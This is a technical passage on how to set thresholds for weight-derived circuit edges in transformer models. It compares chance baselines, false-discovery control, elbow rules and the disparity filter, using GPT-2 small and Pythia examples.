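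With more candidates, more will score high by chance, so a cutoff that seems strict for whole heads can still admit hundreds of accidental edges between parts. If the 608,256 part scores followed a normal distribution, about 820 would be at least three standard deviations above average, and fewer than one would reach five. Merullo and colleagues measured part 8.6.2's five standard deviations against the other parts of the same head, not against a chance distribution, so its score may be less impressive than this comparison suggests. There is also no particular reason to think that the scores are normal.

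### Edges between learned features

Singular directions come from the weights of one head and may not correspond to anything the model represents. Much recent work instead uses learned features, such as those of a transcoder, which is a wide replacement for an MLP. Researchers train the transcoder on the model's activations to imitate the MLP with only a few features active at a time, hoping that each feature will have one recognisable meaning.

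Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream along an encoder vector and writes to it along a decoder vector. If $d_s$ is the decoder vector of an earlier feature $s$ and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of a later feature $t$, the direct connection between them is

$$V_{st} = e_t^\top d_s$$

This is another virtual weight, and unlike the composition score it keeps the sign and the two vectors' lengths. Wang notes that features could enter his map as readers and writers, as heads and neurons do, but leaves this to future work. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes reading circuits in vision transformers this way, from the weights of cross-layer transcoders. Such a graph is weight-derived only in a limited sense, because training the dictionary requires inputs, although computing the edge scores does not.

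Edges between features at different token positions are harder to define, because they run through attention heads. Kamath and colleagues split such an edge into the contributions of individual heads. For features in adjacent layers, with feature vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$, activations $a_s$ and $a_t$, and positions $i$ and $j$, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\, a_t\,\left(v_t^\top W_{OV,h}\, v_s\right) A_h(i,j)$$

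where $A_h(i,j)$ is the head's attention between the two positions. Only the bracket comes from the weights and the learned dictionary. Everything else depends on the prompt, as does their method for explaining why the head attends where it does, so the resulting graph describes one prompt.

### Interference weights

Using features does not get rid of spurious edges, and it may add many more. A model can represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The virtual weights between features then overlap as well. With $n$ features on each side and a $d$-dimensional stream between them, the $n \times n$ table of virtual weights has rank at most $d$. If the table of useful connections has a higher rank, training can only approximate it, and the approximation has non-zero weights where there should be zeros.

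In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied a model that has to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. The ideal weight matrix is the identity, which has rank 100, so a linear map through 20 dimensions cannot copy the features exactly. They trained two copies of the model from different random seeds. The useful weights were positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

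A magnitude cutoff can't cleanly remove interference weights if some are as large as the useful ones. Olah and colleagues built a second toy model to show that this can happen. It squeezes 128 features into 16 dimensions and approximates a sparse random table instead of the identity, and its useful and interference weights overlap in size. They present the note as very preliminary. They also had to search for a setting with this overlap, and it did not last when they trained the model to convergence, so the toy model doesn't show that the problem is common.

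The evidence from a trained language model is stronger. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

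Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude. Sometimes the largest weights are the right ones. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But there is no way to tell from the weights alone where magnitude is informative and where it is misleading.

This model has no layer normalisation, and because it has only one layer, it has no head-to-head edges. Something similar could occur between heads in GPT-2 small, whose 9,216 parts write into 768 dimensions. With 12 parts per dimension, some overlap is unavoidable, and some of the noise in head scores may be interference, though neither the toy models nor the one-layer transformer tests this.

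### Filtering by use

The available remedies bring activations back in. One from Anthropic is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, which multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

The averages are taken over a body of text, so a large weight between features that never occur together drops to zero. A weight also drops to zero if the earlier feature always switches the later one off, even though this suppression is why the weight matters. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that TWERA can diverge considerably from the original weights and depends on the dataset, which limits its use as a weight-based method.

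Turner and colleagues instead score each weight by its effectiveness, an estimate of how much the model's output distribution would change without it, averaged over about 537 million tokens. The "IN" to "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the model's test loss was 3.38), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing weights by magnitude raised the loss far more at every level of pruning.

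Even this filter leaves a dense graph. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, if only slightly. Keeping the 2.43% that supply 90% of the total benefit would still leave about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. For the weights from "IN", effectiveness ranges over ten orders of magnitude with no obvious gap between effective and ineffective weights, so even a score based on the model's behaviour gives no natural cutoff. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of units would help more than a better score.

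## How large a score chance alone would produce

None of these scores has an obvious cutoff. One way to choose one is to work out how high two unrelated components would score and keep only the edges that score higher.

As a simple baseline for their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues estimated the average composition score of random matrices with the same shapes and subtracted it from each real score. Most pairs of heads scored well below that average.

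Those were the scores that the Frobenius-norm bug had distorted. Chris Olah, who wrote the faulty code, has since said that it led the team to misunderstand the induction heads in this model. A random baseline is no protection against this kind of mistake, because code that scores real matrices wrongly will score random ones wrongly too. (Wang also reorders matrix factors to save time, but inside a trace, where this is valid.)

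### Rotating one head at random

Wang defines chance more carefully, by randomly rotating either the writer or the reader in a trained pair within the residual stream, with every orientation equally likely. The rotation changes only the angles between the two heads. The singular values stay fixed, so each head keeps the same balance of strong and weak directions. The distribution of scores over all such rotations is the rotation null.

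Its mean follows from the identity for $C^2$ as a weighted average of squared cosines. After the rotation, each of the writer's output directions is a uniformly random unit vector. The squares of its coordinates along any $d$ perpendicular axes sum to 1, and no axis is special, so each square has an expected value of $1/d$. Any of the reader's input directions can serve as one of these axes. Every squared cosine therefore has the same expectation, and so does their weighted average:

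$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell\,\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}] = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell = \frac{1}{d}$$

In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768, so chance corresponds to a $C^2$ of 0.0013 and a $C$ of about 0.036. This level doesn't depend on the singular values, so it is the same for two heads, two neurons or one of each. It does depend on the model's width, and in Pythia-6.9B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.016. A score of 0.03 would therefore be below chance in GPT-2 small but nearly twice chance in Pythia-6.9B.

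The singular values do affect how far scores scatter around the mean. In terms of the shares $p_k$ and $q_\ell$, Wang's formula for the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\left(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

The sum of squared shares measures how concentrated a component is. It is 1/64 for a head that spreads its strength evenly over 64 directions and 1 for a neuron. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of $C^2$ is only 2% of the mean for two evenly spread heads, but 1.4 times the mean for two neurons. For a pair of heads, $C^2$ averages thousands of squared cosines, so chance variation in any one of them has little effect.

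The z-score expresses a pair's distance from chance in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{C^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[C^2]}}$$

A weak connection can have a high z-score. Wang drew 4,000 random rotations for the pair from head 4.7 to head 8.10 and got a nearly symmetric bell curve, with the trained pair 15.7 standard deviations above its centre. He also reports that a perpendicular pair would be at −36, and from these figures the trained pair's raw score works out to about 0.043, against a chance level of 0.036. The evidence that these two heads are not randomly oriented is overwhelming, but their score is only about a fifth above chance.

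### The projection kernel's chance level

Yamagiwa and colleagues derived a matching reference for the projection kernel. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream, the kernel is approximately normal, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{d_{\text{head}}^2}{d} \approx 5.33 \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,d_{\text{head}}\,(d-d_{\text{head}})}{d\sqrt{(d-1)(d+2)}} \approx 0.11$$

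on a scale from 0 to 64. Two unrelated heads therefore share the equivalent of about five dimensions. These are also the values that Wang's formulas give for two heads with perfectly even shares, after multiplying $C^2$ by $64^2$, as one would expect of a score that ignores strength.

Yamagiwa and colleagues use this reference to measure how far each type of pairing is from random. The kernels between output matrices and later query, key or value matrices are far from the reference. The closest match is between value matrices and later output matrices, which are not directly connected, but the spread of those trained kernels still visibly differs from the reference. They therefore advise caution about significance tests that use the reference as the null, and recommend a baseline built from the observed weights instead.

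### Trained heads are nearly all far from chance

Wang computed z-scores for every pair of heads in seven trained models, and in untrained ones as a check. Each table cell gives the share of pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, then the share at least two below.

| Model | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small | 61% / 27% | 55% / 34% | 25% / 65% |
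| GPT-2 medium | 62% / 20% | 54% / 28% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 70% / 15% | 63% / 23% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48% / 33% | 40% / 39% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 65% / 16% | 50% / 27% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 52% / 12% | 55% / 14% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50% / 10% | 84% / 4% | 31% / 50% |

With random initialisation, 2–3% of pairs fall more than two standard deviations out on each side, close to the 2.3% that a normal distribution would give, so the formulas work. In the trained models, 70–89% of pairs fall that far out in either direction, averaged over the three channels. The query and key figures for Pythia need care because Wang's formula leaves out the rotation by position that these models apply, so strictly it describes a token attending to itself.

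In GPT-2 small, 47% of the candidate edges score significantly above chance. Keeping all of them would give a circuit of about 13,400 edges, too many to be useful as a circuit. A stricter z-score cutoff doesn't help much, because the median z-score among these edges is between 15 and 18, depending on the channel. A cutoff of 15 standard deviations would still keep nearly a quarter of all candidates.

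Many pairs beat chance partly because the rotation null is easy to reject. It assumes that all 768 directions of the stream are equally likely, but a trained model may not use them equally. Suppose every head read and wrote at random within the same 600 dimensions. The expected $C^2$ would be 1/600 instead of 1/768. With the spread of Wang's example pair, a typical pair would then be about ten standard deviations above chance, even though no head had any particular connection to any other.

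### Pairs that avoid each other

Wang calls a pair avoidant if it scores at least two standard deviations below chance. In such a pair, the reader's input directions are closer to perpendicular to the writer's output directions than they would be after a random rotation, so the reader picks up less from this writer than from a random one. In GPT-2 small, 65% of pairs in the value channel are avoidant. Heads in layers 7 to 11 tend to form avoidant pairs with one another. Heads in layer 0 form avoidant pairs with heads in layers 1 to 7 but couple strongly to heads in layers 10 and 11.

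Wang describes the value channel as showing active suppression but does not settle what causes it. Some avoidance follows from arithmetic alone. A reader's squared scores with any 768 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so their average is always 1/768, the chance level. A reader that is more sensitive than average to some directions must therefore be less sensitive than average to others, and it will count as avoiding any head that writes in those other directions.

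The order of events in training suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. After 1,000 steps of training Pythia-160m, 73% of query pairs and 61% of key pairs were already above chance, and almost none were below. In the value channel, 7% of pairs were avoidant at that point, 45% at step 4,000 and 63% at the end. If avoidance were only a consequence of coupling, we might expect the two to appear together. But it's possible that many heads share a few directions early on and spread out later, which would produce the same order without any pressure toward avoidance.

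Elhage and colleagues remark that most heads compose less than random matrices, which supports the same conclusion. But they relied on the faulty scores, so the census is better evidence.

### Pairs of neurons

Comparing scores with chance is much more useful for neurons. The score for a pair of neurons is a single absolute cosine, so Wang can compute the full chance distribution exactly instead of only its mean and variance. GPT-2 small has 622,854,144 candidate neuron pairs.

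| Absolute cosine of at least | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | effectively 0 | 2,066 |

Most neuron pairs look random. The spread of their scores matches the chance distribution to within 3%, and only a thin tail of pairs departs from it. If every pair were random, the largest of all 623 million cosines would be below 0.231 with 95% probability. A cutoff of 0.23 keeps about one pair in 7,900, with little risk that any of them scored that high by chance.

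Wang sets his cutoff at 0.5, a round number that doesn't come from the chance distribution, and calls the 2,066 pairs above it wires. The same cutoff gives between 376 wires (in GPT-Neo-125M) and 6,001 (in GPT-2 large). The wires in GPT-2 small seem to matter on real text, where the activations of two wired neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. But moving the cutoff from 0.23 to 0.5 cuts the number of edges by a factor of 38, and the chance distribution can't justify choosing one over the other, because chance is very unlikely to produce a pair above either.

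### Comparing trained pairs with other trained pairs

For heads, Wang switches to a different standard. He looks for pairs that are exceptional among trained pairs of the same kind, and fits the reference distribution to the model's own scores. Statisticians call this an empirical null. Bradley Efron proposed it for studies that run thousands of tests at once, as in genomics. The selection has five steps:

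1. Sort the candidate edges into strata by channel and by the number of layers between writer and reader. GPT-2 small has three channels and eleven possible separations, so there are 33 strata.
2. In each stratum, find the median score and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median.
3. Give each edge $e$ in stratum $s$ a robust z-score. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the scores are normal:

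$$z_e = \frac{C_e - \mathrm{median}_s}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_s}$$

4. Turn this into a p-value, $p_e = 1 - \Phi(z_e)$, the probability that a standard normal variable would be at least as large.
5. In each channel, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with $q = 0.05$. Sort the channel's $m = 9{,}504$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$, and keep the first $k$ edges.

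The last step controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of kept edges that are false positives. If no edge were exceptional, about $mp$ edges would still pass a p-value cutoff of $p$. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the loosest cutoff at which this number is no more than 5% of the edges kept. The score threshold therefore depends on the data and is lower for channels with more outliers.

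This leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates. For the three channels together, the p-value cutoff is 0.05 × 1,051 / 28,512, or 0.0018, which corresponds to a robust z-score of about 2.9. Wang gives a range of 2.8 to 3.2. About 53 of the 1,051 edges should be false positives. Very few pairs show avoidance by this standard. About 28 are as far below their stratum's median as a selected edge is above it, compared with some 12,000 that are significantly below the rotation null.

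### What the 5% depends on

The 5% figure relies on several assumptions, and some of them look doubtful for attention heads.

The p-values assume that the tail of each stratum is normal. Wang shows that the rotation null of a single head pair, the distribution of its score under many rotations, is close to normal. But a stratum contains up to 1,584 different pairs, each with its own singular values, and there is no particular reason for their scores to follow a normal curve. Small departures from normality matter because the cutoff is far out in the tail. If the null were logistic, which looks much like the normal in the middle but has heavier tails, then with the same median and MAD, about 250 edges would exceed a robust z-score of 2.9 by chance. The real false discovery rate would then be about 24%.

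The tests are also far from independent. A head in layer 0 is the writer in 396 candidate edges, and anything unusual about its output matrix affects all of them. Yamagiwa and colleagues found a hub of this kind in GPT-2 small, head 4.7, which mostly attends to the current token and whose output subspace overlaps the key subspaces of many later heads. Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid under some kinds of positive dependence, so the average false discovery rate may still hold. But false edges that share a head tend to occur together, so the fraction of selected edges that are false in any one model could be well above or below 5%.

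The census compares each pair with its own rotation null, which accounts for how concentrated the two heads are. The selection instead uses the raw score $C$, with the same centre and spread for every pair in a stratum. This brings back the ceiling problem and gives some heads an advantage from the start, so some of the apparent hubs may just be heads with concentrated weights.

The null is fitted to data that contain the real edges. If there are many of them, they widen the fitted distribution and become harder to detect. Wang argues that the median and MAD resist this. When he used the mean and standard deviation instead, the estimated spread grew by up to a factor of five and 61% of the edges disappeared. When he replaced the MAD with the interquartile range, another robust measure, he got 987 edges, all but one of them among the original 1,051. The selection therefore depends little on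 the choice of robust estimator, though a difference of about 4% in the estimated spread changed the number of edges by 6%.

Robust estimators still need real edges to be rare, and Wang doesn't use the empirical null where they aren't. Nearly every head reads the token embedding, so for those connections he reports z-scores but selects no edges. The same objection could apply to connections between heads, since 47% of them are above chance. If a large part of the bulk consists of real connections, the median pair is itself connected, and the procedure finds only the pairs that are more connected than usual. For example, if training doubled every score in a stratum, the same edges would survive, because the median and the MAD would double too. Selecting edges this way may be sensible for a map, but a "false discovery" then means an edge that is unexceptional for its stratum, which the model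 may still use.

A further problem is that each stratum has its own median and spread, and therefore its own score cutoff. In a made-up example, one stratum has a median of 0.040 and a spread of 0.005, and another has a median of 0.060 and a spread of 0.010. At a robust z-score of 2.9, the cutoffs are 0.055 and 0.089, so the threshold keeps an edge that scores 0.056 in the first stratum but removes one that scores 0.085 in the second.

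Wang argues that the geometry of the residual stream changes with depth and that nearby layers share more background structure, so a single threshold for all edges would reflect the most common layer separations. This is a reasonable argument for strata of some kind, but separation is only a rough proxy for depth. Edges from layer 0 to layer 1 share a stratum with edges from layer 10 to layer 11, even though the heads in layer 0 behave quite differently from the rest. The strata also shrink with distance, from 1,584 pairs at one layer apart to 144 at eleven. With 144 independent normal scores, the estimated spread would typically be off by about 10%, which could move a threshold of 2.9 to anywhere between 2.6 and 3.2.

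The value of $q$ is also a choice, and Wang reports the graph only at 0.05. A stricter $q$ can't keep more edges, so the robust z-score cutoff would be at least 3.4 at $q = 0.01$ and at most 2.7 at $q = 0.10$. The number of edges between those two cutoffs depends on the shape of the tail, which the normal approximation doesn't describe reliably.

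## Rules for choosing the cutoff

Controlling the false discovery rate means choosing an error rate, which then determines the number of edges. Other rules set a minimum edge strength, the density of the graph or the number of edges, or place the cutoff at a bend in the curve of scores. In the table below, $C_e$ is the score of edge $e$, $m$ is the number of candidate edges, and rank 1 is the highest score.

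| Rule | An edge stays if | What the rule holds constant across models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | $C_e \ge t$ | Strength |
| Percentile | Its rank is at most $fm$, for a chosen fraction $f$ | Density |
| Top-k overall | Its rank is at most $k$ | Number of edges |
| Top-k per receiving head | Its rank among the edges into the same reader, in the same channel, is at most $k$ | Number of edges into each head |
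| Elbow | It ranks above the point where the sorted scores bend | A feature of the curve's shape |
| Significance | Its p-value is below a limit, fixed or set by the data | Error rate under a null |

Within one model, a fixed score, a percentile and an overall top-k all cut the same sorted list of edges, so each can be set to keep the same edges as the others. Their results differ only when someone reuses a setting on another model, channel or score.

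### From 30 edges to 13,400

For GPT-2 small's 28,512 candidates, the settings in use or in easy reach give very different graphs.

| Rule | Arithmetic | Edges kept | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 per channel | 3 × 10 | 30 | 0.1% |
| Top 20 per channel | 3 × 20 | 60 | 0.2% |
| Top 30 per channel | 3 × 30 | 90 | 0.3% |
| Top 1% | 0.01 × 28,512 | about 285 | 1% |
| Best writer for each reader | 3 × 132 readers | 396 | 1.4% |
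| Top 3% | 0.03 × 28,512 | about 855 | 3% |
| False discovery rate of 5% | Counted from the scores | 1,051 | 3.7% |
| Two standard deviations above chance | (0.61 + 0.55 + 0.25) × 9,504 | about 13,400 | 47% |

The largest graph has nearly 450 times as many edges as the smallest.

The graphs use different edge scores, so a smaller graph may contain edges that a larger one lacks. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the top 10, 20 and 30 edges per channel twice, once with the projection kernel and once with the composition score. Wang selected 1,051 edges using composition scores standardised within each stratum, and 13,400 by comparing squared composition scores with the rotation null. He also folded layer normalisation into the weights, which Yamagiwa and colleagues did not do for their edge scores. A pair in the top 30 by projection kernel could therefore be missing from Wang's 1,051 edges.

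Yamagiwa and colleagues mainly show the top 20 edges. They report that showing 10 gives a sparser diagram and 30 a much denser one, and they acknowledge that there may be better ways to select edges. A fixed count seems reasonable for keeping a diagram legible, but it gives no reason to think that the 21st edge is less real than the 20th.

### Fixed scores and the width of the model

A fixed score is the easiest rule to state and the hardest to carry from one model to another, because the chance level, $1/\sqrt{d}$, falls as the residual stream gets wider. Wang's wires, the neuron pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, are the main published case. This cutoff is 14 times the chance level in GPT-2 small and 32 times in the much wider Pythia-6.9B. It keeps about one neuron pair in 300,000 in the smaller model and one in 72 million in the larger. It would be a mistake to conclude that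 the larger model's neurons are 240 times less connected, since part of the difference comes from the stricter cutoff. (Width isn't the only influence, however. GPT-Neo-125M is as wide as GPT-2 small and has less than a fifth as many wires.)

Multiplying every score by $\sqrt{d}$ helps by putting chance at 1 in every model, but the spread around chance still differs. For two heads that each use all their directions evenly, Wang's variance formula gives $C^2$ a standard deviation of 2.0% of its mean in GPT-2 small, where heads have 64 dimensions, and 1.1% in Pythia-6.9B, where they have 128. A squared score 5% above chance is therefore 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in GPT-2 small and 4.7 in Pythia-6.9B. Because the same strength relative to chance is much stronger evidence of alignment in the wider model, a rule can't hold both strength and significance constant across models.

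### Fixed shares and fixed counts

A percentile or an overall top-k avoids the problem of scale because only the order of the scores matters. But both rules return a graph whatever the scores are. The top 3% of GPT-2 small is 855 edges whether the model is trained or freshly initialised, and you can't tell which from the edge count or the ranking. A researcher who uses one of these rules should at least run it on a random model too and compare the scores at the cutoff.

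A fixed percentile keeps more edges per head as models grow, because the number of candidate edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. The top 1% is 285 edges in GPT-2 small, or two per head, but about 15,200 of the 1,523,712 candidates in Pythia-2.8B, or 15 per head. An overall top-k keeps the same number of edges in any model, so the number per head falls as models grow. Sixty edges have 120 ends, so in Pythia-2.8B they would leave at least 904 of the 1,024 heads out of the graph.

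One could instead use a quota, keeping a fixed number of the strongest edges into each receiving head. Layer normalisation makes the relative strength of edges into two different heads vary with the text, but the ranking of edges into a single head stays the same, and a quota uses only those rankings. A quota of one in the key channel would also keep the link from previous-token head 4.11 to every induction head in GPT-2 small. Yamagiwa and colleagues similarly use each head's best partner to score how much a head acts as a hub.

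But a quota keeps a head's highest-scoring edges even when they are weak. In GPT-2 small, heads in layer 1 can only receive from heads in layer 0, and the two tend to form avoidant pairs. A quota of one still gives every layer-1 head an edge in each channel, even if its best candidate scores below chance, while a later head with five strong writers loses four of them. The quota is also much stricter for late heads, because a head in layer 1 has 12 possible writers and a head in layer 11 has 132. Yamagiwa and colleagues noticed this kind of position bias in their hub scores. They considered dividing by the number of candidates but decided against it because this inflated the scores of early heads.

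### Significance and the amount of structure

An advantage of a significance rule is that it can return an empty graph. If a model has no exceptional edges and the fitted null distribution is correct, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure will usually select nothing. A fixed cutoff of two standard deviations above chance would still select about 650 of 28,512 random edges.

With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the strength an edge needs depends on how many other edges are strong. At $q = 0.05$, a model in which 1% of the candidate edges survive has a p-value cutoff of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or a z-score of about 3.3. If 10% survive, the cutoff is 0.005, or a z-score of about 2.6. An edge with a z-score of 3 is therefore absent from the first graph but present in the second. The cutoff varies because the procedure limits the expected proportion of false discoveries, so a larger set of discoveries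 can include more false ones. A researcher who compares the circuits of two models, or of one model at two stages of training, is therefore comparing graphs with different cutoffs.

Density then varies as well. Wang's procedure keeps 3.7% of the head-to-head candidates in GPT-2 small and 7.6% in both Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, or more than 115,000 edges in each Pythia model. The larger models may really have twice the share of exceptional pairs, but heavier tails in the distribution of ordinary scores would have the same effect. The counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

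### Looking for a bend

An elbow rule tries to let the scores choose the cutoff. One sorts the edges from strongest to weakest, plots score against rank, and cuts where a steep fall turns into a long flat tail. The trouble is in saying exactly where that is. *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (2022) notes that there is no established definition of an elbow, and that most work takes it to be the point of greatest curvature. For a curve $y = f(x)$, the curvature is

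$$K(x) = \frac{|f''(x)|}{\left(1 + f'(x)^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

Curvature depends on the units of the axes, so stretching the plot can move the elbow. Kneedle, a common knee-finding algorithm, deals with this by rescaling both axes to run from 0 to 1. As *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (2024) describes it, Kneedle first smooths the data with a spline, then rescales, and then looks for the points furthest from a straight line. For scores that fall with rank, the line runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the distance to maximise is

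$$D = 1 - x - y$$

Each local maximum of $D$ is a possible knee. With $n$ evenly spaced points, Kneedle accepts it if $D$ then falls by more than $S/(n-1)$ before the next local maximum, where $S$ is a sensitivity that the user sets. With a lower $S$, Kneedle accepts knees more readily and so produces more false positives.

Here are two invented lists of eleven edges, without the smoothing. The scores in both lists run from 0.120 down to 0.020, so $x$ is (rank − 1)/10 and $y$ is (score − 0.020)/0.100.

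| Rank | Score, no gap | $D$ | Score, with gap | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.00 | 0.120 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.09 | 0.117 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 0.16 | 0.114 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.21 | 0.041 | **0.49** |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.24 | 0.038 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.045 | **0.25** | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.036 | 0.24 | 0.032 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 0.21 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0.024 | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0.14 |
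| 10 | 0.021 | 0.09 | 0.023 | 0.07 |
| 11 | 0.020 | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.00 |

In the list with a gap, the knee is at rank 4, the first edge below the gap, so cutting just above it keeps the three strong edges, as it should. In the list without a gap, the knee is at rank 6, halfway down, although the scores don't drop sharply there. $D$ starts and ends at zero, so it must have a maximum somewhere in between whenever the curve sags below the line. On a smooth curve, this maximum is where the score falls at its average rate.

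The curvature definition gives a different cutoff for the smooth list. The list's rescaled curve is $y = (1-x)^2$, whose curvature is greatest at the end, $x = 1$. The curvature definition therefore keeps nearly all the edges, while the other definition keeps about half.

The sensitivity setting $S$ doesn't solve this, because the fall it requires shrinks as the list gets longer. With eleven points, $S = 3$ requires a fall of 0.3, which only the list with the gap achieves. With 28,512 edges, $S = 3$ requires a fall of only about 0.0001, and even $S = 5$, the value that *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* uses in its simulations, requires less than 0.0002, so a smooth curve passes easily. To require a fall of 0.3, $S$ would have to be about 8,550.

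The knee of a smooth curve also depends on which candidates are in the plot. If all 28,512 scores followed the smooth shape above, Kneedle would keep about 14,256 edges. If someone first discarded the lower half as obviously too weak, it would keep about 7,128, because for this shape the knee is always in the middle of whatever one plots. In the list with the gap, removing edges from the bottom leaves the knee at rank 4. Truncating the list is therefore a cheap test of whether an elbow is real. (Smoothing adds a difficulty of its own. A spline tends to round off a sudden drop, which is the one feature worth finding, and *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* warns that the fitted spline can return points outside the range of the original data.)

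### Is there a gap in the real scores?

Mostly indirect evidence suggests that GPT-2 small's edge scores have no clear gap. If they had one, most of these difficulties would disappear. A fixed score, a percentile or an elbow could each be used to place the cutoff in the gap, and small changes in the setting would not change which edges are kept.

Wang's nearest result concerns directions in the residual stream, not edges. For every query, key, value and output matrix, and for the matrices that connect the stream to the model's input and output, he measured how strongly the matrix couples to each direction. He then added these couplings up. With $X$ standing for any one of the matrices, the sum for a unit direction $v$ is

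$$v^\top S v, \qquad S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

The eigenvectors of $S$ are the directions that the model's components share most, and each eigenvalue is the total coupling along its eigenvector. In GPT-2 small the eigenvalues decay smoothly, and Wang describes them as having "no privileged cutoff".

The pooled spectrum had no gap to set the cutoff, so he took the ten leading directions, a round number, and from these picked the two that coupled most to position relative to token identity. On Pythia-160m, deleting the two directions chosen this way destroyed 95.8% of the model's gain from copying repeated text, while deleting the two with the largest eigenvalues destroyed 46%. Eigenvalue size was therefore a poor guide to which directions mattered for induction. The individual edge scores could have a gap even though the pooled spectrum has none, so this result only suggests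 what they might look like.

The neuron pairs are more direct evidence. If the scores had a gap, the number of surviving pairs would hardly change as the cutoff moved across it. Wang's counts for GPT-2 small fall steeply at every step from a cosine of 0.15 to 0.50, so they show no gap, at least at this resolution.

For pairs of heads, some edges drop out of Wang's selection when he estimates the spread slightly differently. Those edges must be close to his cutoff, so it does not fall in a gap in the sorted scores. There could still be a gap higher up, among the few strongest edges, and a published plot of the sorted scores would show whether there is one.

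### A local rule from network science

Except for the quota and Wang's strata, the rules so far apply one standard to the whole graph. Network scientists have long worried about this when some nodes have much stronger edges than others. Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, argue that a global threshold systematically overlooks nodes whose edges are all weak. Their alternative, the disparity filter, keeps an edge if it carries an unusually large share of its own node's total weight.

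For a node $i$ with $k$ edges of weight $w_{ij}$, the share of each edge is $p_{ij} = w_{ij}/\sum_j w_{ij}$. The null hypothesis is that the shares are random, as if someone had broken a stick of length 1 at $k-1$ random points. The probability that a random piece is at least as long as the observed share is

$$\alpha_{ij} = 1 - (k-1)\int_0^{p_{ij}} (1-x)^{k-2}\,dx = (1-p_{ij})^{k-1}$$

The filter keeps an edge if $\alpha_{ij}$ is below a chosen level $\alpha$ for at least one of its two nodes. In a directed graph such as a transformer's, the filter tests each edge once among the writer's outgoing edges and once among the reader's incoming edges.

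The disparity filter works well on the kind of data Serrano and colleagues designed it for. In a network of 1,078 US airports weighted by passengers, a level of 0.05 kept 17% of the edges, 66% of the airports and 83% of the traffic. A global threshold that kept as many edges lost far more airports. The manual for the R package *backbone* (2022) shows the same result on a small hub-and-spoke network, which keeps its shape under the disparity filter but not under a threshold at the mean weight.

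Composition scores between heads are a much less promising case, because they vary too little. For a reader in layer 11, with 132 possible writers in a channel, the filter at 0.05 requires a share of 0.0226, about three times the average. For a reader in layer 1, with 12 writers, it is 2.9 times the average. Compare the pair from head 4.7 to head 8.10, whose score is highly significant but only about a fifth above chance. If the other edges into 8.10 average around the chance level, this edge has a share of about 1.2/96, and

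$$\alpha_{ij} \approx (1 - 0.0125)^{95} \approx 0.30$$

The filter would discard it. Randomly broken sticks have very unequal pieces, so the filter's null model has far more variation than random rotations of a head produce.

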